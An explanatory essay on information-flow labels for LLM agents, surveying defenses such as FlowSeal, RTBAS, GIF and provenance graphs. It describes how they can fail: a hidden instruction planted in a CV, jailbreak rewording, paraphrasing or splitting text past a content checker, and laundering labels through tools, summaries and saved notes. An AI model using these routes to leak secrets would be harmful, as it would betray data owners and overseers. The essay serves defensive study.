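*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find a lower label by testing which documents the model needed for its output. The program first runs the model on all the documents and keeps the output y. To test a lower label L, it removes every document above L and uses perplexity to measure how likely the model would have been to produce y without them. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of the text. If perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ,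 the documents above L evidently weren't needed, and the program can try an even lower label.

Suppose the model gave the pieces of a comment an average probability of 0.8 with the private file in view and 0.7 without it. Perplexity would rise from 1/0.8 = 1.25 to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. With λ = 0.2, that increase is small enough for the program to drop the file. If the average probability without the file were 0.3 instead, perplexity would rise to 3.33 and the private label would stay.

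In the last step, which is the most important for security, the program runs the model again on the remaining documents and returns the new answer instead of publishing y with the lower label. If the program wrongly concludes that the private file didn't matter, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from the file. An attacker who fools the test learns only what the choice of label reveals about the file, which is very little. If the program wrongly concludes that the file did matter, the label stays too high, as it was before the test.

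Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two Llama-2 models from 2023. Of 40 short agent conversations, 20 had a label that could be lowered. The smaller model lowered 17 of these labels and the larger one lowered 19. When the method dropped a source needed for the answer, the text was visibly worse.

In the 20 conversations where the answer needed the less trusted source, regenerating it without that source lowered its overlap with the reference answer by 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger, on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about pairs of news articles, the smaller model found the correct lower label in 57% of cases where one existed. Asking the model which documents it had used worked much less well when there were many possible labels. In a test with 14 documents, each with its own label, the larger model identified the right sets 13% of the time when asked, compared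 with 86% for the perplexity test.

When the program already knows where the output will go, it can skip the search. To write a public comment, it can run the model on the public documents alone. This way, the repository assistant could thank somebody for a bug report even after working on private code.

Before the model acts, a screener in *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) marks the parts of the conversation that the next call needs, and the program blanks out the rest. The call then takes the join of the remaining parts' labels. If that label violates a policy, the program asks the user.

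One proposed screener is a second language model that reasons about what the next call depends on. The other is a small trained network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much worse the model would predict its output if a given word were missing. A small open model can compute these scores for an agent that runs on a much larger closed one. The scores are only a rough guide. Among inputs that a call depended on, 14% scored below 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for an agent based on GPT-4o and 44% for one based on Claude, so blanking out everything below 0.2 would have removed a lot of necessary text.

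As with the perplexity test, overlooking a necessary input reduces quality but doesn't expose secrets, because the model can't leak text that the program has blanked out. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated a policy, and agents under attack completed about 2% fewer tasks. Zhong and colleagues also built a benchmark for accidental leaks, which is more relevant to confidentiality ceilings. On all but one task, RTBAS ran the same calls without confirmation as an ideal screener would have, and it protected secrets equally well.

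Zhong and colleagues criticize the earlier method as slow, estimating that it needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels of secrecy. That estimate looks too high for levels in a simple order, such as public, private and secret, because the search goes down one level at a time and stops at the first failure. The estimate is more reasonable for reader sets, because there are many possible combinations of readers and most can't be ranked against each other.

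In 2026, a group at Columbia University proposed a way to measure influence in bits. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, start from the embedding of a passage, the list of numbers by which the model represents its words. They work out how far the probabilities of the model's next word would move if those numbers changed slightly. If small changes make no difference, the output reveals little about the passage. Near a given prompt, they approximate the model by a linear channel with Gaussian noise, for which information theory provides an exact formula:

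I = ½ log₂ det(1 + τAAᵀ) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τσᵢ²).

Here, 1 is the identity matrix, A describes how changes in the input affect the output, τ is the variance of those changes, and the σᵢ are the singular values of A, which give the sensitivity in each direction. A direction with τσ² = 3 contributes one bit. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and an agent recommends hiring the applicant. The hidden instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria.

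GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in three benchmarks that cover both planted instructions and privacy leaks. Combined with a small model that judges the flagged passages, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a judge at less than an eightieth of the inference cost. A computer-checked proof shows that GIF's measure does not underestimate the true flow, but only for small changes around one prompt and under some assumptions about smoothness. For secrets, the question is what an observer could learn if the file had contained something entirely different, and the proof does not cover a change that large.

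Like the method in *Sightline*, GIF measures an output the model has already produced from the full conversation, so if it misses a flow, the secret can get out. For a confidentiality ceiling, it would be safer to use such a measure only to choose which passages to remove, and then rerun the model without them.

### Each label on its own

Hidden variables move the check from the session to each argument, which removes a safety margin. A plain session label stays private even if `translate` wrongly returns a private text as public. With hidden variables, the model sees only a name for the original text, so S is still public. A translation wrongly labeled public then passes the test in step 1, and the model can read it and quote it in a comment. The source of this leak is `read_file`, the text loses its label at `translate`, and the sink is `post_comment`. The fix is to compute the result's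 label from the labels of the arguments, as FIDES does in step 4, and to ignore a lower label from the tool.

Labeling mistakes at the source also become more serious. Suppose the assistant fetches ten private files, one of them mislabeled as public. With a plain session label, reading any of the other nine raises the label and stops the session from posting in public, so the tenth file is protected too. With hidden variables, the nine stay hidden, but the tenth appears in a session that can still post in public. SecureClaw has the same weakness, and Ma and Schmid list the correct classification of protected fields among their assumptions.

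A team could recover part of the margin by keeping a second label, the join of everything the session has fetched, whether or not the model has read it. Refusing calls based on this label would bring back label creep, but the program could use it to decide which public comments to log or hold for review. That would give reviewers a chance to catch a leak from a mislabelled file that was fetched together with private ones.

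## Wrong labels and deliberate lowering of labels

Every check described so far depends on data entering the session with the right label. Wrong labels usually come from how developers attach labels, or from what the program does when a developer forgets to attach one. People and programs also lower labels on purpose, and the protection then depends on who decides to lower the label and what they know at the time.

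### One label per tool or one per result

Suppose `read_file` can open files in both the team's public and private repositories, and a developer gives the tool a single label. If the label is public, the assistant can post private files publicly, but if it is private, the assistant can't comment on a public issue after reading the project's published installation guide.

Labelling each result avoids this. In an example in Microsoft's documentation, `read_issue` matches an issue's label to its repository with one line of code. GitHub's MCP server can now label individual files and issues too, if the client asks for labels in a header. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the feature, says the server marks data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private ones as private and trusted.

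The server attaches one label to each result. That is enough for a single file, but for a search across both repositories, the server would have to mark the whole list as private. Microsoft's format for exchanging labels over MCP also allows labels on individual fields. An unlabelled field takes the label of the object around it, so a field inside a private result stays private even if the developer forgets to label it.

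These labels describe where data came from, which may not match what it contains. If somebody saves customers' passwords in an ordinary file in the private repository, the file gets the label `private` when it should be `user_identity`, and the assistant may copy the passwords into the team's notes. The team would have to move the passwords or give that file a stricter label.

A classifier that reads the content could catch such a file. *SafeFlow* uses one to assign the initial labels from a fixed list of seven, including one for access to credentials. The rules that run afterwards are deterministic, but they depend on these labels and so miss any credential the classifier overlooks.

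### Defaults for unlabelled data

Developers forget labels, so the program needs a default. In its launch post of May 2026, Microsoft wrote that the Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and asked developers whether they wanted a stricter default. Microsoft's documentation instead lists the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed.

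That is correct for trust but not for secrecy. Untrusted is the most restrictive integrity label, so after a forgotten tool runs, the program refuses calls to any tool configured to reject untrusted sessions. But public is the least restrictive confidentiality label, so data that carries it passes every ceiling.

| Default for unlabelled results | After an unlabelled public issue | After an unlabelled private file |
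|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | planted text may steer protected tools | the file may end up in a public comment |
| untrusted, public | the program refuses protected tools | the file may end up in a public comment |
| untrusted, private | the program refuses protected tools and public comments | the program refuses protected tools and public comments |

The first two rows allow a leak from `read_file` to `post_comment` because the file never gets a private label. A developer can fix this by labelling the results of `read_file`, or guard against all such omissions by setting `default_confidentiality` to `private`.

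Under the stricter default, an unlabelled tool that returns the time of day would stop the assistant from commenting in public for the rest of the session. But a developer would notice that refusal in the first test and label the tool as public, whereas a missing label under the public default causes no error until somebody finds the file on the internet. For an agent with any private sources, the stricter default seems clearly better. It still doesn't prevent every leak, because an unlabelled tool that returns credentials would get the label `private`, and the credentials could then reach any sink with a private ceiling.

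Microsoft also suggests a middle way for MCP tools that come without labels. The program assumes that everything in a call's arguments may flow into the result, and it treats the result as private if the tool requires a login:

ℓ(result) = ℓ(arguments) ⊔ private, if the tool requires a login,
ℓ(result) = ℓ(arguments), otherwise.

This is a sensible guess, since services usually require a login before they return anything private, but it mislabels data in both directions. Public issues fetched through a logged-in GitHub account would count as private, and files on the user's disk, which need no login, would count as public.

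In Microsoft 365, AI-generated content inherits the label of its most sensitive input, but Microsoft advises organizations to decide separately how labels should be inherited when agents read from sources outside its labelling system.

### Two rules for the same tool

Microsoft's documentation contains a second rule for unlabelled tools. If a tool labels neither its individual results nor its output as a whole, the result takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. An unlabelled summarizer that receives a private file would return a private summary under this rule and a public one under the default. The documentation doesn't explain which rule takes precedence. One guess is that the default applies only when the inputs have no labels either.

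For sources, it makes little difference to secrecy whether outputs inherit their label from the inputs or default to public. The input to `read_file` is a file path, which is public if the model has read only public data. A private file would then be labeled public under either rule. A source brings in secrets that were not in its inputs, so someone has to label it. The choice matters more for tools such as `translate`, where the default could remove a label that the text already had.

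A related gap concerns `source_integrity`, a setting that lets developers declare all of a tool's output trusted or untrusted. Microsoft states that this setting overrides the rule for combining input labels, but doesn't explain what happens to the confidentiality half of the label. If the override replaces only the integrity half, a tool that receives private text produces output that is still labeled private. If it replaces the whole label, the confidentiality half presumably falls back to the default, which is public.

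A developer might declare the output of `translate` untrusted because the tool uses outside software. This precaution is reasonable, but it could cause private translations to be labelled public. Microsoft recommends the setting for tools that fetch data, not for tools that transform it, which avoids this case. But a developer who declares an internal personnel database `trusted` may think the tool is now fully labelled, even though its records still enter the session as public.

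Labels on individual results are the safest choice until Microsoft clarifies this, because they have the highest priority and can specify both halves. A team can also test how its own version behaves by passing harmless text with a private label through each tool and checking the label that comes back.

### Exceptions to the ceiling

Even with every label right, a team sometimes wants to publish something that it derived from private data, such as a description of a bug it has just fixed. Declassification is an exception to the ceiling rule. If x is the text, d its destination, c the sink's ceiling and D a decision procedure, the program runs the call if

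S ⊑ c or D(x, d) = release.

A ceiling is strict when D never releases anything. Mozilla's Firefox source code contains a mechanism of this type. It keeps one flag for private data and another for untrusted input, and once a tool call has set a flag, no later call can clear it. New flags take effect only after a separate commit step, so that all tool calls requested in the same turn run under the same flags. This seems safe for secrets, because the model wrote those calls before reading any of their results.

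Most agent systems have some form of D. It can be a fixed rule, a user who approves a blocked call, the owner of the data, or a second model that reads the text.

**Fixed rules.** A fixed rule uses labels, destinations and perhaps the format of the data, but not its meaning. An example is the earlier rule that let the assistant publish one of three prepared replies. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, but a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time. A rule that releases file names because they are usually harmless will also release the name of a file about a secret acquisition.

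*SafeFlow* has a broader rule. It holds back each irreversible action until it has examined the whole workflow, then allows the action if the task requires it and the target is authorized. Both conditions are sensible, but the program checks them against context that a language model has reconstructed, so it may apply them to incorrect facts.

*SafeFlow* reports that the average attack success rate on four benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 69.3% to 12.7%. The rate was between 19.1% and 32.3% when the requests were reworded with known jailbreak methods. These benchmarks cover many harms besides leaks, so they don't show how often the system released a secret by mistake. But the system as a whole evidently isn't deterministic, even though it uses a deterministic rule.

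**Approval by the user.** In the repository assistant, an approval prompt from the Agent Framework might show `post_comment` and the label `private`. The user can't tell from this whether the comment contains secret code or only thanks somebody, so they have to read the comment and remember what the assistant has looked at.

Microsoft's prototype policy for Teams messages produces a more useful prompt, which lists the people who would newly gain access to the content. But it lists them by user ID, which most users won't recognize. A good prompt would probably show the exact text, the private sources it draws on and the names of its new readers. Microsoft's policy skips the prompt in sessions without untrusted data, because no attacker can have caused the message in those sessions.

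The user may also lack the authority to decide. In Microsoft's email example, Alex is allowed to read Priya's sales figures but not to release them to Marco. An approval prompt on Alex's screen lets him release them anyway, without Priya finding out.

**Consent from the owner.** Asking Priya solves this, because she knows how sensitive the figures are and has the right to share them. FlowSeal, the system from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that combines tracking with a content checker, lets an agent request access by naming the records, recipient, purpose and channel. The program forwards the request to the owner. If a summary draws on two records, the agent needs permission for both.

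An owner can still decide badly, because the agent writes the purpose, and an outsider who has misled the agent may have influenced the wording. Outsiders may also impersonate the owner or claim that the owner has already agreed, so the program itself has to get the owner's answer and ignore any consent that appears in the conversation.

It also has to limit each consent to the records the owner approved. FlowSeal's pseudocode checks whether a recipient is trusted before it checks individual records. If an implementation added approved recipients to the trusted list, consent to share one medical diagnosis with a recipient would give that recipient access to all the others.

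An owner's consent can also fail to reach the point of release, so that the system withholds data the owner is willing to share. In one test, outsiders made legitimate requests for private records, and the owners agreed whenever an agent asked. Only 32.7% of the records reached the recipient with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 66.6% with three defences that consist of instructions in the prompt.

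Fewer requests for consent explain only part of the difference, although *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* gives them as the reason. FlowSeal agents made 0.71 requests per run, about a quarter fewer than the 0.92 to 1.01 with the other three, but the share of records delivered fell by about half. Some deliveries must have failed after the request, perhaps because the agent didn't follow up or the program blocked the approved text.

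### FlowSeal's content checker

The remaining kind of decider reads the text itself. FlowSeal (September 2026) tests this approach in detail for personal assistants that hold somebody's private records and also talk to outsiders.

1. Before work begins, the owner or the program registers each sensitive record with its text, category, owner and permitted recipients. Email sender fields and document access lists can supply much of this information.
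2. When the agent reads something, an interceptor outside the model's context runs the call and searches the result for registered records. It adds any that it finds to a list.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor extracts the text and the destination. Trusted recipients get the text, and recipients on a blocklist never do.
4. For everybody else, the interceptor collects the listed records that the recipient may not have. It sends them and the outgoing text to a separate model, which answers either safe or blocked.
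5. If the answer is blocked, the agent gets an error that suggests asking for access. It may also rewrite the text and try again.

The separate model doesn't see the conversation, so an outsider can't manipulate it directly. The outgoing text may still contain wording that an outsider influenced, and FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection.

In the version that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes, every registered record is on the list from the start, whether or not the agent has read it. Tracking reads therefore matters less than one would expect from the design. Listing every record is cautious, but for an assistant with thousands of private emails, the checker would have to compare each message with a lot of text.

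The design comes with a theorem that no text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorized destination unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The proof shows that such text always goes through the checker, but it can't show that the checker's answers are correct.

The theorem also assumes that somebody has registered the record and that the interceptor recognizes the tool as a sink. According to the pseudocode, the interceptor runs any tool outside its lists without a check. A forgotten sink in FlowSeal therefore fails open, just as a forgotten private source does in the Agent Framework.

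#### Leaks without an obvious request

FlowSeal's tests cover three kinds of leak in which nobody openly asks for a secret. In the first, an outsider invites the agent to contribute to a shared document, and the agent treats the disclosure as ordinary collaboration. In the second, the agent tidies a list of true and false statements about a person by deleting the false ones, which reveals that the remaining statements are true. In the third, the request arrives through one channel and the disclosure happens in another, so a check on either conversation alone may miss the connection.

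The baseline below is a carefully written prompt that tells the model to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. The figures are the share of sensitive items leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times.

| Leak | Consent rules in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Entries left undeleted | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

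The same prompt had kept leaks to 1.9–3.0% against two older attacks, both recognizable requests for information. It failed here mainly because the model didn't treat the attack as covered by the rules. FlowSeal's interceptor checks every write, so it doesn't depend on the model to identify when the rules apply. Across all the simulated attacks, FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of sensitive items.

The 3.3% comes from a benchmark of conversations between agents. In one of the failures, the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered, so the checker had no record to compare it with. This is another case of the wrong-label problem, since the detail was private but the program had not labeled it.

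FlowSeal agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five prompt-based defences. With 315 runs each, this gap could be due to chance. That prompt-based defence leaked between 13.3% and 54.7% in the three tests above. None of the ordinary tasks required private data, so the 72.4% shows only that harmless messages usually get through.

#### How much depends on the checker

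*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* also reports what happens when parts of the system are missing. The leak figures are for the shared-document attack.

| Version | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers blocked | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers safe | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No FlowSeal instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
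| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |

With a checker that always blocks, FlowSeal becomes a strict ceiling in a session that starts at the highest label. The agent can't send anything to an outsider without the owner's consent, and in these runs the owners ignored all requests for consent, so the agent completed no tasks. All of FlowSeal's usefulness in this test therefore depends on the checker's exceptions. The checker let nothing through, so for the 1.3% that still leaked, either some text left by a route that the interceptor didn't check, or the model that judged the results made mistakes.

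In the row without instructions, the leak rate is 8.8%, compared with 0.5% for the full system. The paper describes these instructions as a help to the agent and not as part of the security, because the interceptor should stop leaks even from an agent that ignores them. But the full system's low rate seems to depend partly on agents that avoid sending difficult texts to the checker.

The checker can also give different answers about the same text. In one recorded run, the agent rewrote a text more vaguely and asked in advance whether it could send it. The checker answered that it was safe, but when the agent tried to post the text, the same checker blocked it. The second answer prevented a leak, but an agent that keeps rewriting a blocked text gives the checker many chances to be wrong. If the checker missed 1% of leaks and its mistakes were independent, the probability that at least one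 of twenty leaking versions would get through is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Paraphrase is the most common way to get past the checker, especially when a sensitive fact is part of a longer sentence. The checker also blocks some harmless messages that mention a record without revealing its contents. The paper raises the possibility of splitting one fact across several messages that each look harmless, but doesn't test this. The three new attacks were designed to fool the agent, not the checker, so the leak rate could be considerably higher against an attacker who targets the checker.

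FlowSeal also ran in a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts connected through MCP. As in the simulation, the agent had to tidy a list of true and false entries. FlowSeal leaked 0% of the sensitive items. An earlier defence, in which a model only advises whether to share something, leaked 34.7%, partly because its judgement relied on wording from the outsider's own page.

But the test counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word in what the agent wrote to Notion. An agent that deleted the false entries might have revealed just as much without being counted. Whether the checker can catch this probably depends on the tool. If an edit replaces the whole page, the outgoing text includes the true entries, but if the tool deletes one entry at a time, the checker receives only the false ones.

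The extra calls raised the cost of a simulated run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents and made it 37% slower, which is acceptable for most assistants. The paper doesn't compare FlowSeal with FIDES, so it is unclear how many of the harmless messages FlowSeal let through could also have been sent using hidden variables, without a model judging their content.

For the repository assistant, a content checker seems reasonable for ordinary private code, where the team could live with an occasional leaked detail. It's harder to justify for passwords. The program could consult the checker only up to a certain level of secrecy, and run a call if

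S ⊑ c, or S ⊑ private and D(x, d) = release.

A session that has read anything labelled `user_identity` would then get no exceptions, however harmless the checker finds the text.

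## Intermediate tools within one session

Secret data often passes through another tool before leaving a session. If the data comes out with a lower label than it should have, that step has laundered it. Suppose the repository assistant sends a private file to `translate` and then tries to post the translation. Whether the ceiling on `post_comment` still works depends on what the program checks before running that call.

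| What the program examines | What it finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The session label, after the model has read the file | private | refuse |
| The argument's label, if `translate` labels all its output public | public | leak |
| The argument's label, computed from what `translate` received | private | refuse |
| The tool that produced the argument | `translate`, which holds no secrets of its own | leak |
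| The argument's wording, compared with the file | no match | leak |

Intermediate tools don't affect a strict session label, because the label can't fall once the model has read the file. The other designs block fewer harmless calls, but they need a correct record of where each argument came from.

### Tools that transform data

With hidden variables, as described earlier, only the translation's own label can stop a leak from `read_file` through `translate` to `post_comment`, so the program has to compute that label from the inputs. For a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the rule that Costa and colleagues use is

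ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊔ ℓ(data that f may read).

The first term is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call. The last term is the easiest to forget. Suppose `translate` consults the team's private glossary, which contains the names of unreleased products, and includes one of those names in its translation of a public issue. Every argument was public, so only the last term makes the result private. The rule counts everything the tool *may* read, so the result would be private even if no glossary entry were relevant.

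Somebody has to declare what each tool may read. This is easy for a tool the team wrote, but the team may not know what an outside translation service looks up.

A transforming tool usually doesn't know how secret its input was, so any label it attaches should only be able to raise the computed one:

ℓ(final) = ℓ(result) ⊔ ℓ(attached by the tool).

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a label that a tool attaches to its results overrides any inherited label. If a developer marks every translation as public, the translation of a private text would presumably be labeled public too. Tools like `translate` are safer if they attach no label and let the output inherit one, provided that the installed version supports this inheritance.

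The join is too strict for some tools. A tool that counts the lines in a private file returns a number labeled private, although few teams would mind publishing it. A team that wants to publish such numbers can write a release rule for that tool without changing the general rule.

### Summaries and paraphrases

Many organizations already search outgoing text for sensitive words. This fails when a model summarizes the text first. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call the problem semantic laundering. Let T(t) be the set of security labels on a text t, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model, such as a summary or a translation. Semantic laundering occurs when

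T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t),

which means that the new text has lost at least one label, even though the meaning has survived.

In their example, an engineering log describes a bug in a project codenamed Titan, which is under a non-disclosure agreement. A first rewrite replaces the name with "flagship project", and a second reduces the entry to a statement that login security has improved. A filter for "Titan" would block the original but let both rewrites through. The log is the source, the label is lost at the first rewrite, and the sink is whatever publishes the result.

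Wu and Gong's description includes the condition that the meaning survives, but the formula omits it, and the condition matters in this example. If the agreement protects only the existence of the project, the last version arguably reveals nothing secret, and dropping its label would be reasonable. But the filter lets the text through only because a word is missing, and it would also let through a paraphrase that described the whole project.

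Wu and Gong's repair is to attach labels to the origin of a text instead of its wording. If τ(d) is the true set of labels on data d, and π is the rule for passing labels on, they require

π(τ(d)) ⊇ τ(φ(d)).

The new text may then have too many labels but never too few. A text with several sources gets the union of their labels, which is the join again. The summary still comes from the log, even if a model changes every word. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) likewise defines the spread of labels by cause, so new data inherits a label if the content of the old data contributed to it, even if none of the original words remain.

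Neither definition includes a way for a program to determine what contributed to an output. Within one session, the program can treat everything the model has read as contributing to everything it writes, which gives the session label. Otherwise the program has to estimate influence, with the risks described earlier.

Wu and Gong tested their own system, Distributed Sentinel, on 160 violations and 40 legitimate cases that they wrote themselves. It caught 96% of the violations, while a keyword filter caught 48%. In the 20 cases where the information passed through intermediate agents or tools, Distributed Sentinel caught all of them and the filter caught 13. Wu and Gong deliberately left words such as "confidential" out of the benchmark, so a keyword filter might do better in an office where people mark their documents.

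Distributed Sentinel's higher detection rate came with false positives. Its reported precision of 0.93 implies that it blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate cases, whereas the keyword filter blocked none. That is a lot of harmless messages, although the rate is probably lower in ordinary work because the legitimate cases were designed to resemble the violations.

Distributed Sentinel also depends on wording more than the theory suggests. A small language model must first link phrases in a message to entries in a company database, choosing from a shortlist that the program compiles partly by matching words. If the model doesn't link a phrase to Titan, the program may never attach the label that the rule is supposed to preserve.

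### The guarded pipe and the ordinary argument

A program can also check one route between two tools carefully and leave another open. Liu (2026) observed this in HCP, a runtime that Liu built, in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a benchmark of MCP-style runtimes. HCP can keep a note's content in a vault and give the agent a handle that refers to it. The agent can then ask HCP to send the content to another tool through a data pipe. HCP first checks that the handle belongs to the caller and is still valid, that the caller may write to the destination, and that the destination accepts personal data if the note contains any.

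An agent with permission to read the note can also request the text itself. The model can then pass that text as an argument to any later call, where it is an unlabeled string.

Liu tested both routes with the same caller, note and destination. When the destination didn't accept personal data, HCP refused to send the note through the pipe. But when the agent read the note and passed the same text as an ordinary argument, HCP wrote it to that destination. A separate access-control gateway Liu built for comparison did the same. Removing the caller's permission to write to the destination stopped the leak, but would also stop every legitimate write there.

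In this leak, the note is the source, the label is lost when HCP passes on the plain text, and the destination tool is the sink. Liu states that the rule for source labels isn't full information-flow control. The benchmark's headline result doesn't show the gap because Liu counts the ordinary-argument cases separately. In the main test, HCP blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks.

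One repair is what Liu calls a sealed read, in which the agent gets only a handle for a classified note and can't ask for the text. Another is a session budget, an idea from the earlier system ChainCaps. After a sensitive read, the budget closes certain sinks for the rest of the session. Liu compared these controls on unmodified MCP servers for files, web requests and a browser, in a network with no outside connection.

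| What the agent does | Permission check on each call | Session budget | Explicit pipe or sealed read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a secret to a file or web address that mustn't receive it | leaks | blocked | blocked |
| Reads a secret, then sends an unrelated note | finishes | refused | finishes |
| Copies a secret to a permitted private file | finishes | refused | finishes |
| Sends a secret it already knows in plain text | leaks | blocked | leaks |
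| Copies a secret whose label is missing or wrong | leaks | leaks | leaks |

The session budget works much like a plain session label, and it blocks the unrelated note through ordinary label creep. It also blocks the permitted private copy, because it doesn't account for private destinations. A separate ceiling for each sink would allow that copy, just as `save_note` accepts private text in the repository assistant.

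Handles don't help in the known-secrets row, because sealing the password file can't protect a password the user has already pasted into the conversation. The session budget blocked this case only because the agent had also made a sensitive read, after which it couldn't send anything to an outside address. Without that read, the password would probably have leaked.

Sealed reads also prevent the agent from showing a note to a user who is allowed to see it. In Liu's measurements, they added at most 0.2 milliseconds to the median file copy. The tests used scripted calls, so the table shows what each control permits but not how often a model would attempt such a leak.

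FIDES already combines the two repairs, since it hides secret values and raises S if the model inspects one. HCP could close its gap the same way, by keeping a session label and raising it whenever it releases the text behind a handle. Label creep would then affect only sessions in which the model needed to read something secret.

### Searching back through a provenance graph

A program that looks only at the tool that produced an argument will stop at `translate` and never find `read_file`. A provenance graph avoids this by recording the whole chain. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes ARM, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and builds such a graph during the session. The graph has a node for each tool call, each result and, where needed, each field of a result. (ARM also records refused calls.) Edges lead from a call to the data it returned, and from that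 data to any later call that uses it as input. For the repository assistant, the chain would be

`read_file` → file → `translate` → translation → `post_comment`.

Before each call, ARM follows the edges backwards to find all the call's ancestors, however many steps away they are. It tracks trust, using five levels that run from tool descriptions at the bottom to the developer's instructions at the top. If τ(u) is the trust level of a piece of data u, the trust level of a call v is the lowest among its ancestors:

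MinTrust(v) = min τ(u), over all data u among the ancestors of v.

ARM refuses the call if this is below a threshold. By default, a single untrusted ancestor is enough.

In one of Chinaei's scenarios, an agent reads an untrusted email that asks for a payment, passes the text through a formatting tool, and tries to send the result to the finance department. A simple baseline checks only whether a tool call's argument appeared earlier in the session, so it matches the text to the formatting tool's output and allows the message. ARM traces the text back through the formatting tool to the email and blocks the message.

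In another scenario, a contact record contains a name from a trusted source and an email address that an outsider supplied. The baseline lets the agent write to that address because it appeared in an earlier result. ARM checks the address field separately and blocks the message, although it would let the agent use the name. This works only if a developer has labelled the fields individually, since a field without its own label takes the trust level of the whole record.

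ARM's trust levels wouldn't stop the repository assistant from publishing a private file. Only the team can write to the file, so its content counts as trusted, and the comment would go out unless another of ARM's checks, such as its search for credentials, happened to catch it. But the same search works for secrecy if the program joins confidentiality labels instead of taking the lowest trust level:

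ℓ(v) = ⊔ ℓ(u), over all data u among the ancestors of v.

The program would run the call only if ℓ(v) ⊑ c. When every tool result has the correct joined label, the search gives the same answer as checking the argument's label. It becomes useful when a label is wrong. If `translate` marks its output as public, the search still finds the private file behind it. If the team finds that a file was mislabeled, it can correct that label and trace everything that came from the file. An approval prompt could also list the private sources behind a comment to give the user something concrete to judge.

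The search is reliable only if the edges are correct. ARM's procedure starts from a list of the data that went into a call. The program can easily compile this list when the agent passes a variable or a handle. When the model writes the argument itself, the program must either link it to everything the model has read, which brings back the session label, or guess its sources from the wording, which fails for paraphrases.

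Fields may introduce another gap. Chinaei's edges lead from a field to the result that contains it, so a backward search from a field doesn't reach the call that produced the result. If `translate` returned the translation as one of several fields, the search might miss the private file. Linking each field to the call's inputs would fix this. None of the scenarios combines a chain with separate fields, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

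The evidence for ARM is limited. Chinaei built three scenarios by hand, each designed so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome, and didn't measure how many harmless calls ARM would refuse. The baseline is also weaker than existing systems, as Chinaei acknowledges. FIDES joins the labels of a tool's inputs and can label fields separately, so with suitable labels and policies it should handle both scenarios without a graph.

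### When the program summarizes the history

When a long session fills the context window, many agents compact the conversation. A model summarizes it, and the program discards the original messages and continues with the summary. The messages' origins and labels can be lost in the process. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that coding agents can lose track of who said what if they flatten the conversation into plain text before summarizing it. Agents that keep the speaker in a separate field avoid this. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss when an agent rewrites what it has read into long-term memory.

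The same can happen to secrecy. Suppose the program computes S by joining the labels of the messages currently in the context window. If compaction replaces a private file from `read_file` (the source) with an unlabelled summary, S falls to public, although the summary may still describe the private code. The assistant can then post that description in a comment through `post_comment` (the sink).

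The repair is to store the label outside the text, in a field that the model can't write to. For messages m₁ to mₙ, the program sets

ℓ(summary) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ).

A note inside the summary saying that it contains private material is not enough, because the next summary may omit the note. The risk is lower in a program that keeps S as a separate running value, because compaction doesn't change that value. If the program uses a provenance graph, it should keep the old nodes and their labels after discarding the text, and link the summary to all of those nodes.

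Compaction could even be a safe time to lower S, which Microsoft is considering. The program could have a model summarize the public messages without access to the private ones, and store a second summary, of the private messages, in a hidden variable. If the new context window contained only the public summary, S could return to public. But everything the assistant wrote after reading the private file, even harmless remarks, is also labeled private and would have to go into the hidden summary. The public summary would include the issue the assistant was supposed to answer, but the assistant would need to look in the variable to find its conclusions.

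## Stores, memory and other agents

When a session ends, its label S disappears, but anything the assistant saved remains. `save_note` has a private ceiling, so the assistant may use it to save private text. Whether that text is still protected the next day depends on the note store and on what the program has recorded about the text.

### A note saved and read back

Suppose a team member asks the assistant on Monday to find and note the cause of a bug. On Tuesday, a colleague asks it to use the notes to answer a public issue about the bug.

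| Session | Call | Label of the data, or ceiling of the sink | S afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | `read_file` | data: private | private | run |
| Monday | `save_note` (cause of the bug) | ceiling: private | private | run |
| Tuesday | `read_note` | no label, so public by default | public | run |
| Tuesday | `post_comment` (cause of the bug) | ceiling: public | public | run |

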